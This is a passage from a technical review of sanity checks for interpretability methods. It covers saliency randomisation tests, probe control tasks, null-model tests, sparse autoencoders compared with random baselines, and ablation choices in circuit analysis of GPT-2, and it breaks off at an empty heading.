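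This mathematics passes the removal test because it lets a researcher predict from a new method's rules whether that method is at risk. Without it, the randomisation experiments would only show which tested methods passed or failed. The rank-one theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, whose backward pass isn't a matrix product of this kind, but *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a theory that covers both guided backpropagation and the methods the theorem covers.

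### Objections to the saliency test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but a correct map for a random network might highlight it too. In that case, similar maps for the two networks are not evidence against the attribution method.

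To avoid this, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the network trained on this task, but highlighted both photographs for a random network. Guided backpropagation therefore passed, and they conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient.

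Yona and Greenfeld's experiments show that guided maps depend on training to some extent. This is compatible with the account by Nie and colleagues, since training could make the filters unresponsive to baboons. But the experiments compared different networks, so they don't address the complaint that guided maps ignore the chosen class within a single network. A user who wants to know why a network scored "cat" above "dog" still learns little from a map that would be the same for either class.

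Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the similarity measure. To compare patches A and B of two maps, SSIM uses a factor of

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives 0.50, and a covariance of zero gives 0.005. Low similarity counts as success in this test, so a method that returned fresh noise every time would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason that the plain gradient did so well.

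They also argue that there is a limit to how much an accurate map should change when upper layers are randomised. Suppose the lower layers compute φ(x) and the upper layers compute g(φ(x)). If φ does not depend on a pixel, neither does the output, whatever g is. An accurate map must therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after g is randomised. In networks with connections that skip layers, the signal can also bypass a randomised layer. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network and found that its output scores for 1,000 classes stayed correlated with the original ones, so its maps should also have stayed similar.

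Binder and colleagues also blurred parts of images and checked which maps best predicted the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. Binder and several co-authors helped invent LRP, so they have a stake in the result. Tests that alter images also have problems, since Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of methods depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Still, the point about noise follows from the formula and seems right.

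A method can fail the original test unfairly, or pass it only because its maps are noisy. Tasks with a known answer, like the pairs of photographs, help with both problems, because a map of pure noise would not pick out the espresso. Researchers can also check whether a method depends on the class by keeping the trained network and comparing the method's maps for two classes, as Sixt and colleagues did. The SSIM between such maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For Integrated Gradients, the remedy is to keep the signs. The original test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and compares the maps by correlation instead of SSIM, but noise would pass that version too.

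### Control tasks for probes

Probes have to be trained, so they can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks, which give every word a random label, to measure this. In a control task for parts of speech, "walk" might become a preposition everywhere, whether the sentence uses it as a noun or a verb. A probe's selectivity is

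selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a large probe gets 97% on real tags and 92% on random ones, and a small probe gets 95% and 70%. The large probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is 5 points, compared with 25 for the small one, so the small probe's result is better evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern for parts of speech, where linear probes were about as accurate as probes with hidden layers and more selective.

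Low selectivity is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues take it to mean that we can't tell whether the probe relied on the relevant structure, not that it didn't. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model, and it scored 74% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper suggested that it was the best at relying on the model rather than on its own learning. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. This seems fair, because a probe needs to identify the word the network has just read in order to look up a memorised tag, and it gets that information from the activations.

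Control tasks rule out different explanations depending on how they assign random labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict whether patching in a state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can solve it only by detecting position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Selectivity against this second control was positive for all 50 probes in the main results, so they could distinguish states that recover the answer from those that don't, even when position didn't help.

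### A hypothesis test against random networks

Control tasks change the labels and leave the network alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test that can change the network instead. It has four steps:

1. Choose a statistic T that measures how good an explanation is, such as a probe's accuracy or the correlation between attribution scores and the effects of real interventions.
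2. Choose a family of null models, such as copies of the network with random weights.
3. Draw B null models and run the whole method on each, including the training of a new probe.
4. Calculate p = (1 + the number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

If B = 20 and no random network matches the real one, p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If three do, p = 4/21, or about 0.19. The added 1s count the real network as one of the draws. If training made no difference to the score, the real network would be equally likely to have any rank among the 21 networks, so it would come first 1 time in 21. Without the added 1s, p would be 0 whenever no random network matched the real one, and 20 draws can't justify that much confidence.

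The test is valid for any number of random networks B, but B limits how small p can get. With 20 draws, a single random network that does as well as the trained one raises p to 2/21, or 0.095, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 draws, the smallest possible p is 0.0099.

This test produced the sentiment result for BERT described earlier, in which no layer was distinguishable from 100 random copies. For part-of-speech tagging, using 500 sentences, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. Those layers' advantage over the random copies was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common tag.

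Testing each layer separately raises the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. BERT has 12 layers, and the simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/12, or about 0.004. No layer can reach that threshold with fewer than 239 random copies, so 100 are not enough. It would take less compute to run a single test that uses the best layer's accuracy as the statistic, both for the real network and for each random copy.

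### A random network still computes something

One might object that a network with random weights is unlike a dead salmon because it receives the whole input and passes much of it on. Adebayo and colleagues themselves cite work in which untrained image networks produced features useful for classification or removed noise from images. A probe that finds parts of speech in a random BERT may therefore be correct, and if it does no better on a trained BERT, training has not removed that information.

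This is true, but it changes only what we can conclude when a trained layer fails the test. As with sentiment, much of the information is already in the words, so the layer may still contain all of it, but we have no evidence that training added any. Suppose a probe gets 85% on the trained network and 80% on random ones, while guessing gets 50%. For the claim that the property can be read from the activations, the relevant margin is the 35 points over guessing. For the claim that the network has learned to represent the property, it is the 5 points over random networks. Papers often make the second claim but report the larger margin.

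The same reasoning applies to saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues note that a map that ignores the weights may still reflect the network's architecture, and that people can use it for tasks that require only knowledge of the architecture. Debugging a trained network also requires information about its weights.

### What each null model can rule out

Full randomisation is only one option, and each null model answers a different question.

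| Null model | What it preserves | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input | Did training add anything? |
| Random layers on top of trained word vectors | Also what the word vectors contain | Do the layers add anything to the word vectors? |
| One block random | The training of all other blocks | Does the training of this block matter? |
| Partly trained network | Early training | Did later training add anything? |
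| Activations rotated at random | All distances and angles | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
| Labels shuffled | The network and its activations | Are the activations related to the labels at all? |

Some of these null models would be pointless for a given claim. A linear probe does just as well after the activations are rotated, because it can rotate its direction to match, so no linear probing result could beat that null model. But rotation would be a sensible comparison for a claim that single neurons stand for single concepts. Shuffled labels have the opposite problem of being too easy to beat, since almost any probe on almost any network will do better if the input contains some clue to the label.

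*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting such artefacts "a low bar". A small p-value rules out only the null models in the comparison. If most of the positive film reviews are of comedies, a probe that detects genre could pass as a sentiment probe. It could also beat every random copy, because a trained network probably represents genre better than a random one does. A probe that does detect sentiment would pass too, even if the network never uses that information to produce its output. Comparison with random networks can't distinguish these cases. A researcher also needs reviews in which genre doesn't predict sentiment, to check which of the two the probe detects, and an intervention on the activations, to check whether the network uses that information.

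## Sparse autoencoders compared with random baselines

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to discover a network's own features, whereas a probe looks for a property chosen in advance. Nobody has a list of the network's features to check the results against, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect signs, such as how well they reconstruct activations and how easy their features are to describe. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested whether the same signs appear when part of the SAE, or the network under study, is random.

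### From superposition to a loss function

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, which works if only a few features are active at once. An activation h with n entries is then

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where f₁ to fₘ are the directions of the features, m is much larger than n, and nearly all the coefficients a are zero. At most n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but a high-dimensional space has room for far more that are nearly so, and a few active features then interfere with each other only slightly.

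An SAE tries to work backwards from h to the features. Its encoder computes a list of coefficients z, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The columns of D are the learned directions, and the function σ sets most entries of z to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the entries of z. Newer architectures mostly differ in how they keep z sparse. TopK keeps the k largest entries for each input, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of different sizes.

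The true directions f do not appear in this loss. If the reconstruction is good and few entries are active, researchers infer that the columns of D match the true directions. They reason that a dictionary of wrong directions would reconstruct badly with so few active entries.

That argument has a gap, because the loss can be lower for a wrong dictionary. Suppose "animal" and "dog" are perpendicular features of length 1, and "dog" is never active without "animal". For a text about a dog, the true dictionary reconstructs the activation perfectly using two entries with coefficients of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary that replaces "dog" with the blend (animal + dog)/√2 also reconstructs the activation perfectly, but it needs only one entry, with a coefficient of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ.

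Even random directions can reconstruct well if there are enough of them. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with any given vector, so it accounts for about 12% of the vector's squared length. If each of 20 directions in turn accounted for 10% of what was left, together they would account for 88%. An SAE selects all its directions in one step, which is less efficient, but it can still reconstruct fairly well without the true directions.

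### A test with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used the superposition equation to make artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with settings that matched the data, 3,200 entries with 20 active at a time. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest learned direction.

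In the easy version, all features were active equally often. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three architectures explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and for BatchTopK only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8. In the more realistic version, the most common features were active about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

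The uneven feature frequencies explain much of this result. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore miss thousands of rare features with little loss of explained variance. Explained variance also did not distinguish the SAE that found 43% of the features from those that found 8%.

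Reconstruction is still some guide to quality. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same architectures on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 entries active, the architectures that explained more variance also learned directions that were, on average, more similar to the true features. Explained variance and average similarity were 0.90 and 0.64 for TopK, 0.84 and 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.80 and 0.32 for BatchTopK, and 0.77 and 0.31 for Matryoshka. BatchTopK therefore explained 80% of the variance with directions that mostly looked little like the true ones.

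The exact percentages may not carry over to language models. The artificial data had 20 active features in 100 dimensions, which is more crowded than in the paper's other experiments, where the SAEs used 80 to 320 active entries for activations with 2,304 dimensions. But the artificial features were also independent, and Korznikov and colleagues expect the correlations in real networks to make recovery harder.

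### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by fixing part of an SAE at random values and training the rest:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the directions in D stay random, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the directions that determine when each entry becomes active stay random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and D.
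- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the directions in D can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The researchers compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and on Llama-3-8B. They scored interpretability by having one language model describe a feature from the texts that activated it most, and another use that description to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. Sparse probing measured how well the best feature could detect a concept such as a profession. To test causal editing, they replaced some of the SAE's feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as its language.

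The best baseline on each test came close to the trained SAE, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. However, the last two scores come from different baselines. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one entry | Probing, five entries | Causal editing |
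|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE throughout. The editing score averages how often an edit changes what it should and how often it preserves what it should, so an edit that does nothing gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The Frozen Decoder's 0.55 is therefore only slightly better than making no edit, while the trained SAE scores well above that, at 0.72. At layer 19 the trained SAE gets only 0.51, so the near tie there is very weak evidence about whether training helps.

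The Soft-Frozen Decoder does best on editing, but it is also the least random of the three. Korznikov and colleagues derive an upper bound of 10⁻³¹⁵ on the chance that an arbitrary feature direction lies within the allowed distance of any of the 73,728 random starting points. They conclude that the decoder's success must come from "vanishingly small adjustments" to nearly random directions.

The bound is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A learned direction can be useful without matching the feature exactly. Let r be its random starting point and f a feature perpendicular to r, both unit vectors. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f has length 1 and satisfies the constraint. Its cosine similarity with f is 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. This baseline can therefore learn a good deal about the network's features, and the tiny probability is decorative in the sense used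 here.

A follow-up experiment in the same paper is better evidence. Raising the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the highest possible similarity with f from 0.6 to 0.31, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. Nearly random directions can evidently get a fairly good score.

"Match" also slightly overstates how well the random baselines did overall. Across the layers and models tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, though often by small margins. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and explicitly say they are not a verdict against SAEs.

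### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap and colleagues instead kept the SAE intact and randomised the network, as in the null models for probes. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions:

- the trained network
- a network with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix
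- the same, but with the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input) left in place
- the network as it was before training
- a noise control, in which the trained network received a fresh random vector for each word, even when the word was repeated

A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words activated the feature. The scores for trained and random networks were much closer to each other than to those for the noise control.

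A possible explanation is that random weights preserve superposition in their input. If the input to a layer is a sparse mixture Fa, where the columns of F are feature directions, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WF)a, a sparse mixture with the same coefficients but new directions. If the word "nature" has its own direction in the input, it still has one in the output, and an SAE can find it. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks tend to produce fairly sparse outputs even from noise, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

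A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, so it gets a high interpretability score. To see how common such features were, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. If pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on word t, its entropy is

H = Σ pₜ log₂(1/pₜ)

A feature that responds only to "nature" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to 16 words has an entropy of 4 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in random ones, so it distinguished the two where the interpretability scores did not. High entropy alone doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, since the noise control had high entropy in every layer. It is better evidence when the feature also has an accurate description.

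The paper's first version, titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a network has learned to compute. The current title claims only that automated interpretability metrics do not distinguish trained from random networks, and the current version adds that SAEs may well capture more from trained networks. The central finding is the same in both versions, and it supports the narrower claim. Similar scores could mean that the features are equally simple or that the score doesn't reflect the difference between them, and the entropy results favour the second explanation.

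Two earlier studies had already found that SAEs give different results on trained and random networks. In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and on a copy with random weights. The random copy gave many single-word features, but the researchers could make little sense of the rest. A 2024 study used networks trained on chess and Othello games, where researchers know many of the features to expect, such as "there is a knight on f3". SAEs recovered this kind of information better from trained networks than from random ones.

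### Testing the tests

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six metrics in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. One check ran each metric five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For sparse probing with one entry, two single-run scores had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. In the table above, the Frozen Decoder scores 0.029 below the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, so the threshold doesn't apply directly, but a near tie on such a noisy metric is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

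Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data with known features. Sparse probing scores tracked the SAEs' true quality reasonably well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on the tasks where a correlation was expected. But when the probe could use 16 entries to detect a single feature, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. As with explained variance, better SAEs tended to score higher, but a mediocre SAE could still get a nearly perfect score.

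Two of the metrics did much worse. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the SAE entries most closely linked to a concept and tests whether this harms a probe for that concept more than probes for related ones. When it removed 50 or more entries, its scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Spurious Correlation Removal tests whether removing the entries for a misleading cue makes a classifier that relies on that cue less biased. At the standard setting, it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either metric.

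Even the better metrics often failed to distinguish similar SAEs. When Chanin trained four variants of one architecture with three seeds each, only 7 of 34 metric settings showed differences between the variants that exceeded the noise, and four of those measured reconstruction. Researchers who use one of the other 27 settings to compare single runs may be choosing the luckiest seed rather than the best variant.

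### Comparisons with simpler methods

If SAEs find the concepts that a network uses, we might expect them to help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They simulated a practitioner who uses validation data to pick the best of a set of ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the activations. They then added probes built on SAE features to the set and checked whether accuracy on new data improved.

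With plenty of data, adding SAE probes lowered performance slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions where the right features should help more, with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. SAE probes still gave no consistent gain. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they also did worse when some training labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data.

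Several apparent advantages of SAEs shrank or disappeared when the baselines improved. An SAE feature that responded to punctuation revealed a flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended with a full stop, but logistic regression applied to other text revealed the same flaw. Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use a whole prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared such probes with baselines that used only the last word, the SAE probes did better on 19.6% of datasets. This fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole prompt.

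*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model, which means changing its activations so that it writes about the concept. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, taken from existing labels of SAE features. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is high only if the output is fluent, follows the instructions and includes the concept.

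| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen from labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing the feature from labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAE often had a suitable feature but the feature labels pointed to another one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the result. However, counting words scored 0.914 without using the network, so a score of 0.917 on this dataset is weak evidence that a method has found something inside the network.

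In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results of its own and announced it was giving SAE research lower priority. According to Chanin, the team's results on a safety-related probing task agreed with those of both groups.

### Better ways to choose features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that earlier work steered with the wrong features. Some features mainly detect patterns in the input, and others mainly affect the output. In one example, amplifying a feature that responded to the word "primary" had almost no useful effect, and at high strength made the model repeat "school". Amplifying a feature for hair produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. To find features that mainly affect the output, Arad and colleagues amplify each feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much more probable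 its associated words become.

On AxBench, Arad and colleagues got steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 at two layers of Gemma-2-9B by keeping only SAE features with a high output score. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140. The filter explains only part of the improvement, since Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 before applying it. At the later layer, it accounts for only a quarter of the improvement. Each AxBench concept also belongs to a particular SAE feature, so removing features probably removes the harder concepts, while the scores for the other methods cover all the concepts.

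Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels instead. They matched SAE features to tags, such as "baseball", that users gave posts on Stack Exchange forums, and kept the best matches. On several forums, steering with these features was about as good as LoRA, though still worse than prompting. The new labels were simpler, and prompting also improved with them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that taking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy, and suggests adding features that resemble the direction found by a probe.

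These results weaken the claim that SAEs are bad for steering. They don't show that SAEs find a network's true features, because a direction can steer a model without being one of the units it computes with. The difference between two average activations can also steer a model, and researchers don't treat that as evidence that it is such a unit. Failure on a practical task is equally indirect evidence about whether SAEs find true features. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even the true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, since ordinary probes can already combine activations in whatever way works best.

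### From whole dictionaries to single features

Good scores don't show that a dictionary is correct. SAEs that missed over 90% of the known features reconstructed well, and SAEs with partly random components scored almost as well on some tests as trained ones. Chanin also cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their features. At most one of two such dictionaries can be the complete list of true features, and if both score well, we can't use the scores to tell which.

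A metric may give trained and random networks the same score because it is weak, so equal scores also don't mean that the features are absent. The entropy measure and the board-game networks show that better tests can find a difference. Comparisons between SAEs are still valid as long as the metric has passed checks like Chanin's and the gap in scores is larger than the metric's noise.

A claim about an individual feature can hold even if no claim about the dictionary does, because researchers can test features one at a time. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a feature with the automatic label "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase almost perfectly in English (0.99 on the same scale as the AxBench detection scores), but the score fell to 0.64 when they translated the texts into French. They then tried translations of "living room" into 15 languages, and the feature responded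 most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. The original label was wrong, but the description "the English phrase 'living room'" fits these results, and further texts could still refute it.

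## Ablation as a test of circuit claims

Translating texts into French can show what activates a feature, but not whether the feature affects the network's output. To test that, researchers change its activation and measure how the output changes. Such interventions are also the main evidence for claims about circuits, which are broader because a circuit should account for a whole behaviour. Researchers can't simply remove a component from a running network, because later layers need some value in place of its output. The result depends on which value they choose.

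### What replaces the missing component

In an ablation experiment, a researcher overwrites one component's activation and measures how the network's output on a given input changes. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero, mean ablation with its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation with its value on another input.

Suppose a network adds up the outputs of two components and answers "yes" if the total is above 5. The first component always outputs 5. The second outputs +1 when "yes" is correct and −1 when "no" is, so the network is always right. If we zero-ablate the first component, the total is 1 or −1, so the network always answers "no" and is wrong whenever the correct answer is "yes". Mean ablation and resampling both replace 5 with 5, so neither changes the network's answers.

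Both results are correct. The network needs a 5, but the 5 carries no information about the answer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the inputs used and preserve whatever is constant.

For the second component, mean ablation inserts 0, the average of +1 and −1. The component never outputs 0, so this puts the network in a state that no real input produces. Resampling inserts only values that the component does output, which is one reason Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* recommends it.

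Activation patching usually means resample ablation with a carefully chosen second input. For the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", a researcher might write a corrupted version with three different names, so that no name is the obvious continuation. The researcher runs the network on the corrupted sentence, saves the activations, then runs the original sentence and overwrites one activation with its saved value. If the preference for "Mary" drops, the preference depended on that activation. The researcher can also run the corrupted sentence and insert an activation from the original. If the preference for "Mary" returns, that activation was enough to produce it.

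Ablating a component in the original run and restoring it in a corrupted run can give opposite answers about whether it matters. Suppose the output is max(a, b), where a and b are both 1 on the original input and 0 on the corrupted one. In the original run, the output stays at 1 if either is replaced with 0 and falls to 0 only if both are, so someone who ablates one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. But setting either one to 1 in the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1. With min(a, b), ablating either component in the original run lowers the output to 0, but restoring only one in the corrupted run leaves it at 0.

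### The indirect object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known circuit claim. It studies how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference (the right name's raw score minus the wrong name's) was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

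GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from earlier words to later ones. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of them do most of the work, in three main steps:

- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before and pass on the position of its first occurrence.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next group away from "John".
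- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Of the other four groups, two help to detect the repetition, one pushes against the right answer, and one acts as a backup.

To test the claim, Wang and colleagues defined F(C) as the average logit difference when they mean-ablate every head outside the circuit C. They took the averages from sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, so an ablated head keeps the grammar and loses the clue. With M for the whole model, they set three criteria:

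- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit, so circuit and model still match after losing the same heads.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there is a set K of other heads such that |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K∪{v}))| is large.

In the max example, a circuit containing only a is perfectly faithful, since the output is 1 with or without b. It is not complete, because if we remove a from both the circuit and the model, the circuit outputs 0 and the model still outputs 1. The circuit containing a and b is complete, and it is also minimal, because once b is gone, removing a lowers the output from 1 to 0.

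The real circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's, so it retained 87% of the performance. Every head had an effect of at least 1% for some choice of K. In the completeness test, the differences were small when K was chosen at random or as a whole group of heads, but a search for the worst K found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit fails this test.

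"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a smaller circuit that leaves out the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so it beats the full circuit on faithfulness alone. But when the researchers removed the same heads from circuit and model, either in random sets or in whole groups, the smaller circuit matched the model less closely than the full one did.

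The circuit also implies a way to fool the model. If the model answers with the name that isn't repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence that mentions Mary again raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit, but the prediction could have failed, and it tests the proposed algorithm more directly than the 87% figure does.

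### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that did not normally move the name to the output took over. The researchers suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of the network. But in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated attention layers in other language models and found that another layer often compensated, even in models trained without dropout.

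Self-repair is harder to detect than the redundancy in max(a, b). Suppose the output is a + b, where b = max(0, 1 − a), and a is 1 on every normal input, so b is 0. Ablating either component alone leaves the output at 1, because b is already 0 and rises to 1 when a is ablated. Inserting b's normal value into another run would not reveal its role, since that value is always 0. But if we hold b at 0 while ablating a, the output falls from 1 to 0, and this drop is a's direct effect.

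Wang and colleagues had found the name movers with path patching, a version of this technique that replaces a head's activation only along chosen routes. They chose the routes that reach the output without passing through other heads. A small drop after ordinary ablation shows that the behaviour can survive without the component, but the network may still normally use it.

### One circuit, many scores

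Miller and colleagues remeasured the indirect object circuit with different kinds of ablation. The choices they list include the replacement value, the direction, the word positions, and whether to ablate nodes (whole components) or edges (connections between two components). Ablating a node changes the input to every later component, while ablating an edge changes the input to only one. No two of the seven earlier papers they compared had made the same choices.

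Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the circuit's score substantially. Using resampled activations instead of averages lowered it, and ablating every word position instead of respecting the positions specified in the circuit lowered it again. With edges and specific positions, which the researchers consider closest to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

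The score even depended on whether averaging came before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. If we average first and then divide, the circuit recovers 2/2.05, or 98%. If we divide first, the sentences score 75% and 1,000%, which average to about 540%. Miller and colleagues found a few sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and worried that the circuit matched the model only on average.

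*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) argues that these extreme scores are mostly harmless. They usually occur where the model barely prefers one answer, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero. In the example, the circuit and the model differ by less on the sentence that scores 1,000% (0.9) than on the sentence that scores 75% (1). The small denominator explains the outliers well, but not the difference between nodes and edges.

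Miller and colleagues explain part of that sensitivity using tiny transformers compiled from a program instead of trained, so that the true algorithm is known. One of these transformers computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. It has an edge that carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. As with the component that always outputs 5, zero ablation destroys this information and resampling leaves it intact, so the edge belongs in the circuit only under zero ablation. An earlier study had used the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer when testing three search algorithms that rely on resampling. The algorithms appeared to make mistakes, but all three were perfect when judged against the resampling circuit.

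The choice of ablation therefore partly determines which question the experiment answers. A researcher who wants the indirect object circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all should use zero ablation. Mean ablation suits someone who takes this for granted and asks how the model chooses between names. But some choices that affect the circuit's score have nothing to do with the question. For example, the score rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages.

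### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

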